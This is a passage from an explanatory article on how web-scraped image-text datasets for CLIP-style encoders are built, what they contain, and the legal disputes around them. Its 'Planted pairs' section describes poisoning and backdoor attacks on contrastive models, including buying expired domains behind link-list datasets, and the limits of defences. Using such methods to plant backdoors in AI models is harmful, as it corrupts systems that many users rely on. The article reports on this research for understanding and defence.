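The cap added 4.7 points, more than either of the earlier steps. The capped and uncapped sets are the same size, so the gain comes from the change in the mixture of subjects. The LAION row is probably too low, since LAION's own team reported 62.9% for the same encoder and dataset. With that figure, matching would be behind LAION without the cap and ahead by 2.6 points, instead of 5.5, with it.

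MetaCLIP's data also outperformed CLIP's with larger encoders, scoring 70.8% against 68.3% with ViT-B/16 and 76.2% against 75.5% with ViT-L/14. Xu and colleagues then applied the method to 10.7 billion matched pairs and raised the cap to 170,000, which left 2.5 billion pairs. A ViT-L/14 trained on these pairs with the same training budget reached 79.2%.

These results show that the published procedure is enough to reach CLIP's accuracy from a public crawl, without using a CLIP model as a filter. They are also good evidence that balancing subjects matters, but they don't show that the procedure explains CLIP's own accuracy. OpenAI collected its data from websites it hasn't named, and if their captions were better than Common Crawl's, the source would explain part of that accuracy. OpenAI's one relevant experiment suggests otherwise, since 15 million of its private pairs gave almost the same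 average score as 15 million from Flickr. Only OpenAI could settle the question, by removing the cap from its own selection and retraining.

Meta had to guess parts of the recipe for CLIP's dataset, and models trained on Meta's version score higher than CLIP, so the two datasets are similar but not identical. Some of the advantage may be specific to ImageNet, whose classes are on the list of queries used to select the data.

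Meta published the code and the number of matches per entry, so other teams can run the method on their own data. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) used the code to pick half of Conceptual Captions. A model trained on that half scored 12.9% on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for the ordinary CLIP baseline on half the data and 17.4% for a model trained on the full set. Balancing didn't make up for the lost pairs on this small, already cleaned dataset.

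### A list of links is not a fixed dataset

LAION, COYO and DataComp distribute links because the pictures belong to other people and would take up hundreds of terabytes. Each team's copy therefore depends on when it downloads the images, because some have disappeared and some links now lead to a different picture. The table shows how much of each collection researchers could not download:

| Collection | Links published | Loss reported | Share missing |
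|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 2022 | 14% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 2023 | 6% |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 2023 | About 10% |
| DataComp | 2023 | 2024 | More than 10% |
| DataComp, smallest pool | 2023 | 2026 | 10% |
| DataComp, filtered part of a larger pool | 2023 | 2026 | 32% |

The LAION-400M figure comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who obtained 377 million images. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the LAION-5B figure, and *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) gives the first DataComp figure.

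The losses don't rise steadily with time and are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the download software, how often it retries and which websites block it. *Theia* (2026), which describes rebuilding a collection of incident photographs, attributes its losses to both deleted pages and defences against bots.

Few of the losses come from websites that have closed down. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that only about 1% of the Conceptual Captions images were on expired domains when they checked in 2022. Kakao Brain couldn't download 14% of the same dataset at about the same time, so most of the missing images were on sites whose domains still existed. The owners had presumably deleted or moved the files, or blocked the download.

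Missing images probably lower scores a little, but nobody has measured the effect separately. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* reports that CLIP models trained on the DataComp images that were still available came close to the published scores but did not match them. If images vanished at random, losing a tenth of a large dataset should matter little, since random subsets of DataComp's pool did only slightly worse than the whole. But a single site can block thousands of downloads at once, so the missing images may be concentrated in particular subjects.

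Replacing dead links keeps a dataset the same size but changes its contents. The software behind *Theia* fetches another link whenever a download fails, until it has 100,000 images. Two teams that did this a year apart would get somewhat different images.

Some dataset builders publish a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Gadre and colleagues did this for DataComp. LAION-5B's hash covers only the link and caption, so it can't be used to detect a changed image. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten collections they studied adopted integrity checks after their warning. A hash can't restore a lost image, and checking it also rejects harmless copies that the website has resized or saved in another format. COYO's fingerprints tolerate such changes, but it is easier to make a different image that matches them.

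The other remedy is to store the pictures, which requires permission. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes 12 million public-domain images that its maintainers archive themselves. If they have to remove an image, they replace it with one of about 25 million others that is similar in content, size and other features, to keep the dataset's statistics stable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) introduces CommonCatalog, which relies on Creative Commons licences for the same purpose. Both datasets avoid dead links, but ALIGN's dataset is 150 times the size of Public Domain 12M.

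### What the leading models disclose in 2025 and 2026

Most leading developers now release weights, as OpenAI did for CLIP, and say little about their data. For example, *Clipstral* (2026), Mistral's paper on a model it released in November 2026, gives the size of every layer, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the compute used in the main stage, about 75,000 GPU-hours. From these details, an outsider can work out that training made roughly seven passes through the image data. But the paper says only that the 7.6 billion image-text pairs contain no duplicates and come "from different sources".

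Google says somewhat more about the data behind SigLIP 2, whose weights Tschannen and colleagues released. The data come from WebLI, which *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes as 10 billion images with text in over 100 languages, gathered from public websites and extensively filtered. Google's researchers could compare English-only and worldwide versions of WebLI, but nobody outside the company can repeat that experiment. Some companies disclose even less about their commercial systems. Clipstral's developers left Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and similar products out of their comparison because they are available only through an online service, without access to the weights.

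In *OpenVision*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, released image encoders with between 6 million and 632 million parameters, along with the training recipe and public data. They report that these models match or beat OpenAI's CLIP as the image encoder in LLaVA-style systems. They also state that no recent alternative to CLIP was fully open. That is too strong if it includes the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, which had public code and links.

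*OpenVision 2* (2025) describes its training data, Recap-DataComp-1B, as entirely public. Anyone can inspect the images and captions, but OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million private pairs, helped choose the images, and a LLaVA model rewrote the captions. The private pairs therefore influenced the choice of images and probably the captions too.

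## What unknown origin lets into the data

Scraping alt text captures almost none of what a full record of an image-text pair would include: who made the picture, who appears in it, who put it online, the date, the terms of use and why the pair was selected. Each row in DataComp's pool holds a link, a caption and technical details such as the image's size and hash. LAION's rows are similar, and Google and OpenAI haven't even published the links behind ALIGN and CLIP.

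A link is little help in finding where a picture came from. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four parties behind a picture on the web: the person it shows, its owner, its uploader and the host of the site. A link identifies only the host, and often not the original one, because many pictures spread from site to site. In DataComp's pool, Hong and colleagues found a military document that showed a US social security number. They traced it to a social media account in the name of the person on the document, but the pool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the pool.

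Without a record of origin, dataset builders have to judge each pair by its contents, and only software can do that for billions of pairs. Audits of the public datasets have found a lot that the software missed.

### Hateful text and illegal images

*Multimodal datasets* examined LAION-400M soon after its release and found image-text pairs containing rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes. LAION had already filtered these pairs by CLIP score, but that filter tests only whether a text fits its image, so a pornographic image with an accurate caption can easily pass.

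Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, then tested whether a larger dataset has proportionally more hateful text. They took 100,000 texts from each of the 160 files that make up LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The program pysentimiento scored each text from 0 to 1 on hatefulness, targeting of particular people and aggression. The *hate content rate* is the percentage of texts with at least one score above 0.5.

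| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate content rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Implied number in the whole dataset | About 1.2 million | About 8 million |

The rate was 15% higher in the larger dataset, which had more than six times as many flagged texts. Birhane and colleagues report a rate increase of about 12% because they compare the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals.

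A larger random sample of the same web pages would have the same share of hateful text, so size alone can't raise the rate. LAION applied a looser CLIP-score filter to the larger dataset, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. They also suspect that LAION drew more heavily on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl as the dataset grew. Their comparison can't separate these causes from size, but in practice they tend to occur together, because getting more pairs from the same archive means accepting worse ones.

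The absolute rates depend on what the program classifies as hate. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call ordinary political rhetoric. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, because the same program scored both.

Filtering the images leaves most of the hateful text in the dataset. LAION supplies a score for how likely each image is to be unsafe for work, and recommends dropping images that score 0.5 or more. Of the images this would drop, 6.25% had text that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But few images would be dropped, so these figures imply that about two-thirds of the hateful texts would remain. Some of the worst, including texts about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures. Birhane and colleagues recommend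 filtering images and text together, and publishing the raw scores so that users can set their own thresholds.

It is unclear how much hateful text affects a model when it makes up only 0.3% of the dataset. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested models trained on the two LAION datasets and found racist stereotyping, particularly of Black men, which grew worse with dataset size. This evidence is only suggestive, because the larger dataset also had a looser filter. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives later auditors annotations of the people shown throughout that dataset, whereas most earlier audits covered only a subset, a single topic or the text.

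In December 2023 LAION withdrew LAION-5B after David Thiel of Stanford found images of child sexual abuse among the linked images. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the material that had been detected. Even one such image is a serious crime, however small its share of the dataset, and a larger crawl is likely to contain more of them. Because LAION distributes links, everyone who built a copy of the dataset also risked downloading the illegal images.

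The new release did not change existing copies or trained models, and subsets of LAION-5B had already been used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen. Removing a link from one list also does not remove it from other lists drawn from the same archive. DataComp's curators acknowledge that their pool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, although they applied their own filters for sexual content.

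Thiel could find the material because the list was public. OpenAI and Google also tried to keep adult images out of their data, but outsiders can't check how well they succeeded.

### Personal data that survives cleaning

DataComp's curators warned that their pool very likely contained sensitive data, and they blurred faces to make it less accessible. To see what remained, Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest pool, a random 0.1% of the whole, in April 2025. They used software to read text inside the images, searched that text and the captions for names, identity numbers and similar details, and checked matches by hand.

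The data contained credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. Another 142 pairs linked a full name to a person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Many of these came from news sites, where people had presumably agreed to appear in an article but not in a training set.

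For résumés, Hong and colleagues estimated a total for the whole pool:

1. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" matched 3,770 pairs, of which 3,634 still had a working image.
2. After removing illegible and obviously fake documents, they had 805.
3. They counted a person as real and traceable only if an online profile or news article matched at least three details, such as job title, city and university. That left 168.

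The 168 résumés came from the smallest pool, a random thousandth of the full one, so the full pool is estimated to have between 136,000 and 200,000. Most of the 168 gave contact details, and some gave the person's race, disability, criminal record or children's birth dates. Most of the images came from image-hosting sites, and 20 of the résumés appeared on more than one.

#### Why blurring missed faces

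DataComp's face blurring depends on SCRFD, a free detection program that marks a box around each face it finds. The download software then blurs everything inside the boxes. In the curators' own comparison, SCRFD found about 91% of faces and Amazon's commercial program found 94%.

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's program on 100,000 random images. It reported at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. They checked these by hand and confirmed that 854 showed real human faces, while the rest were drawings or false alarms. That rate implies that between 100 and 119 million images in the full pool have an unblurred face. Most of the faces are tiny, with a bounding box under 400 square pixels, so identifying someone from the face alone would often be hard. Others are clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

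The estimate is a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the published boxes show where the faces are.

#### Names and locations inside image files

Some image files partly record their origin in *Exif tags*, details that a camera or editing program writes into the file. DataComp's download software extracts these tags. In the smallest pool, about 102,000 images had a location tag, and in a sample of 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave an exact latitude and longitude. About 6% of the images with exact locations also had a full name. Scaling these figures to the full pool gives roughly 29 million images with exact locations, about 1.7 million of them with names.

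The same tags could help identify a photographer who wants credit or payment. A useful provenance record can't publish everything known about a picture, because the details that identify the owner may also reveal where someone lives.

#### Removing oneself from a dataset

Hugging Face, which hosts DataComp's links, offers a tool that lets people search for their data and request its removal, but they first have to suspect that it is there. When one person found their medical records through LAION-5B, someone from LAION replied that the site hosting the images was responsible. The host is responsible for the image file, but removing the file doesn't remove the caption from the dataset, and captions often contain names.

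Scale adds to this harm because more pairs include more people. A larger dataset may reduce any one person's influence on a trained model, but duplicates counteract this. *Into the LAION's Den* cites a finding that nearly 30% of LAION-2B's pairs, about 700 million, are duplicates, and that image generators can reproduce examples that occur many times in their training data. An encoder such as CLIP outputs vectors, not images, so it can't leak an image this way. Encoders can still reveal personal information, even with blurring, since models trained on DataComp's blurred images could predict race and gender much better than chance.

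European law protects personal data even if it is publicly accessible. California and Oregon partly exempt information that people have made public themselves, and Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption shouldn't cover mass scraping. Oregon also requires consent for processing any personal data of a known child. To comply with these laws, someone needs to know whom a picture shows, where that person lives and who published it, but a dataset row with a link and a caption rarely includes those facts.

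### Planted pairs

Randomly wrong captions mostly cancel out in training, but an attacker can plant false pairs that all teach the model the same error. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes two such attacks on contrastive models. *Targeted poisoning* makes a model misclassify one particular image as something the attacker has chosen. A *backdoor* makes it misclassify any image that carries a chosen mark (the trigger). The model still performs well in most other settings, so a good ImageNet score doesn't rule out an attack.

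According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), Carlini and Terzis created a backdoor by poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data. Such a small share can be enough because almost no ordinary pairs contain the trigger, so the rest of the data does little to weaken the association the model learns from the poisoned pairs.

A backdoor in a contrastive model can also spread to other systems. Contrastive training teaches an encoder where to place images in a vector space instead of which fixed label to choose, so a backdoor distorts the vectors. Every classifier built on that encoder starts from the distorted vectors, and many systems reuse such encoders.

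Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker could insert examples into a curated dataset, which is hard to do. Web scraping removes that obstacle because anyone can publish an image with alt text. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can also tamper with a finished dataset if it is distributed as a list of links. The list usually stays the same for years while some of its domains expire. Anyone who registers an expired domain controls what later users download from it, while the dataset's captions stay the same. Sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia, pose a related risk because a malicious edit has to last only until someone copies the page.

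About 1% of Conceptual Captions images were found on expired domains, more than ten times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor. The figure measures exposure and is not evidence that anyone has carried out an attack. An attacker would also have to control enough suitable images, which not every expired domain would provide.

A larger dataset might dilute planted pairs. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, it takes about 3,300 pairs in Conceptual Captions but 1.8 million in ALIGN's dataset, which is far more work. If an attack needs roughly the same number of pairs whatever the dataset's size, scale offers little protection. This second possibility is a serious concern for rare subjects, because even a very large dataset has few ordinary pairs about them to outweigh the false ones. Larger datasets also draw on more websites, and nobody can review them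 all.

#### Defences and their limits

Published hashes let a user reject an image that has changed since the builder first downloaded it. But hashes don't protect against pairs planted before the builder collected the data, and would only help preserve those pairs.

Filtering by CLIP score should remove pairs whose caption plainly contradicts the picture. But the filter is usually another contrastive model trained on unchecked web data, so the same kind of attack could affect it.

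**Robust training** is the least developed of the three. Many defences for ordinary classifiers look for suspicious labels, but contrastive training has no labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* calls for defences that examine the vectors instead. SigLIP's sigmoid loss tolerates random corruption better than the softmax loss, but Zhai and colleagues did not test it against false pairs that agree with one another.

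Good provenance records would help with all three, because a dataset builder could check how long a site had existed, whether its owner had changed and how many pairs came from one source. If the dataset is private, only the laboratory can make these checks.

### The photograph in the Hamburg case

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his photos in LAION's collection and asked for their removal. LAION replied that it kept only links to publicly available images, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Kneschke sued in Germany because LAION, while building LAION-5B, had downloaded one of his pictures and checked whether it matched its caption, the same check that CLIP-score filtering performs.

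According to a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reprinted in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION downloaded a preview of the photo from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021. The site's terms prohibited access by automated programs. The photographer lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024 and again in the Higher Regional Court in December 2025.

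The appeal court agreed that downloading the preview made a copy, and that neither Kneschke nor his agency had consented. It nevertheless found the copy lawful under two exceptions in German copyright law:

- **Text and data mining.** Anyone may copy lawfully accessible works in order to analyse them automatically for information, unless the owner has reserved that use. Whether a picture matches its caption counts as information, the court held, so the later use of the dataset for training was irrelevant. An owner's reservation is valid for online works only if it is machine-readable, and Kneschke hadn't shown that the agency's plain-language ban was machine-readable in 2021.
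- **Scientific research.** Non-commercial research organisations may copy works for the same kind of analysis. The court counted LAION as one, although companies can use its dataset too, because it makes its results available to everyone.

Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report of the hearing, says the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy but left open whether it was justified. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. Koch said the court would have to refer any open questions about the underlying European directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which could delay a final answer for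 a long time. The Federal Court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The ruling will cover only the making of the dataset, as Koch stressed. In a case about a language model, a Munich court held that the text-and-data-mining exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying in the training itself (LG München I, 2025). It also held that a model contains a copy of a work that it has memorised. A user of LAION's dataset could therefore infringe copyright in Germany even if LAION did not, at least if other courts follow Munich.

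What counts as machine-readable affects many more images than this one photo. Websites commonly use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Common Crawl follows it, but DataComp's links come from crawls made between 2014 and 2022, and many sites didn't restrict scraping for AI until 2023. Hong and colleagues found that DataComp's download software skips images that carry an opt-out tag but ignores robots.txt. A site that opted out in 2023 would therefore have to tag every picture to prevent the software from collecting them. Since the dataset doesn't record the terms that applied when the crawler visited, neither the owner nor the user can easily establish whether there was a valid objection at the time.

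### Getty's case and the place of training

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, which Stability had trained partly on LAION data. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The judgment of 4 November 2025 therefore doesn't decide whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful.

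The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an imported article. But she ruled against Getty on this claim, while finding some trade mark infringement. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she later allowed Getty to appeal but refused Stability permission. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, and Getty also has a case against Stability in California.

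Even unusually good documentation of the dataset wasn't enough to settle this dispute, because each country's law also depends on where the copying happened, and few datasets or models come with a record of that.

American courts have ruled on training itself, though so far mainly for text. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (June 2026), an analysis of a proposed law, reported dozens of pending lawsuits and only three trial-court rulings that directly decided whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. In one of them, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge found that training a language model on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. He also approved of Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, but rejected the idea that an AI company may keep every pirated book it downloads. The source of each copy affected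 the outcome, so a developer without records of its sources would struggle to use the favourable part of such a ruling. The ruling doesn't settle how to treat pictures from open websites, which are neither purchased books nor files from a pirate library.

A larger dataset makes each picture less important to the final model but includes work from more copyright owners. Asking permission for each of 5.85 billion pairs is impractical, so dataset builders depend on copyright exceptions and opt-outs.

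### Disclosure rules and the missing registry

Owners can't object to a use they don't know about, so lawmakers have begun to require information about training data. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Because the summary describes only the main data collections and websites, a photo agency might learn from it that a developer had scraped its site, which is more than Google has disclosed about ALIGN, but a photographer could not learn whether a particular picture was in the data.

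A California law already requires developers of generative AI to post a general summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Almost any web-scale set of images will contain some, so an individual copyright owner learns nothing new from that disclosure.

Assembly Bill 412 would have gone further by giving owners a right to ask about their own works. Under the latest text, in California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), the process would have worked as follows:

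1. The owner proves their identity and gives the developer the works' registration numbers from the US Copyright Office.
2. The developer searches its training data for exact or very similar copies, using methods that can recognise a picture after cropping, resizing or a change of file format.
3. Within 30 days, the developer sends the owner a list of the works it found.
4. If it doesn't, each further day counts as a separate violation. After giving notice and 30 days to put things right, the owner can sue for $1,000 per violation or for actual losses, whichever is greater.

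Actors' and artists' organisations supported the bill, and technology industry groups opposed it. One Senate committee passed it by six votes to two, but another held it back on 13 August 2026, and it went no further that session.

The main practical objection is that no registry links images on the web to their owners. Copyright exists without registration, and most photographers never register most of their pictures. The bill avoided this problem by covering only registered works, which would have left out a large share of the images in any web crawl. Even for registered works, a developer could not search billions of images using only a registration number, which does not show what the work looks like. The search requires a copy or fingerprint of the picture, and the bill did not require owners to send a copy good enough for training. A small preview might have been a workable compromise,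 since image fingerprints can survive resizing.

The bill also exempted models trained only on datasets that anyone can obtain for free. A developer using only LAION's public list would probably have escaped the duty to search, on the reasoning that owners could search the list themselves. Such a search is of limited use to a photographer, because the list is organised by link and caption, and copies of one picture may appear under many different links and captions. LAION used to have a public website for searching LAION-5B by text, but it is no longer available.

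Neither the bill nor the EU rule was written for image encoders. A.B. 412 applied to systems that generate content, but CLIP and ALIGN produce only vectors. A developer could therefore train an encoder on billions of unlicensed pictures, and the owners would have no right to ask about them unless the encoder became part of a generator. Even then, a developer who used another company's encoder might not have the training data to search.
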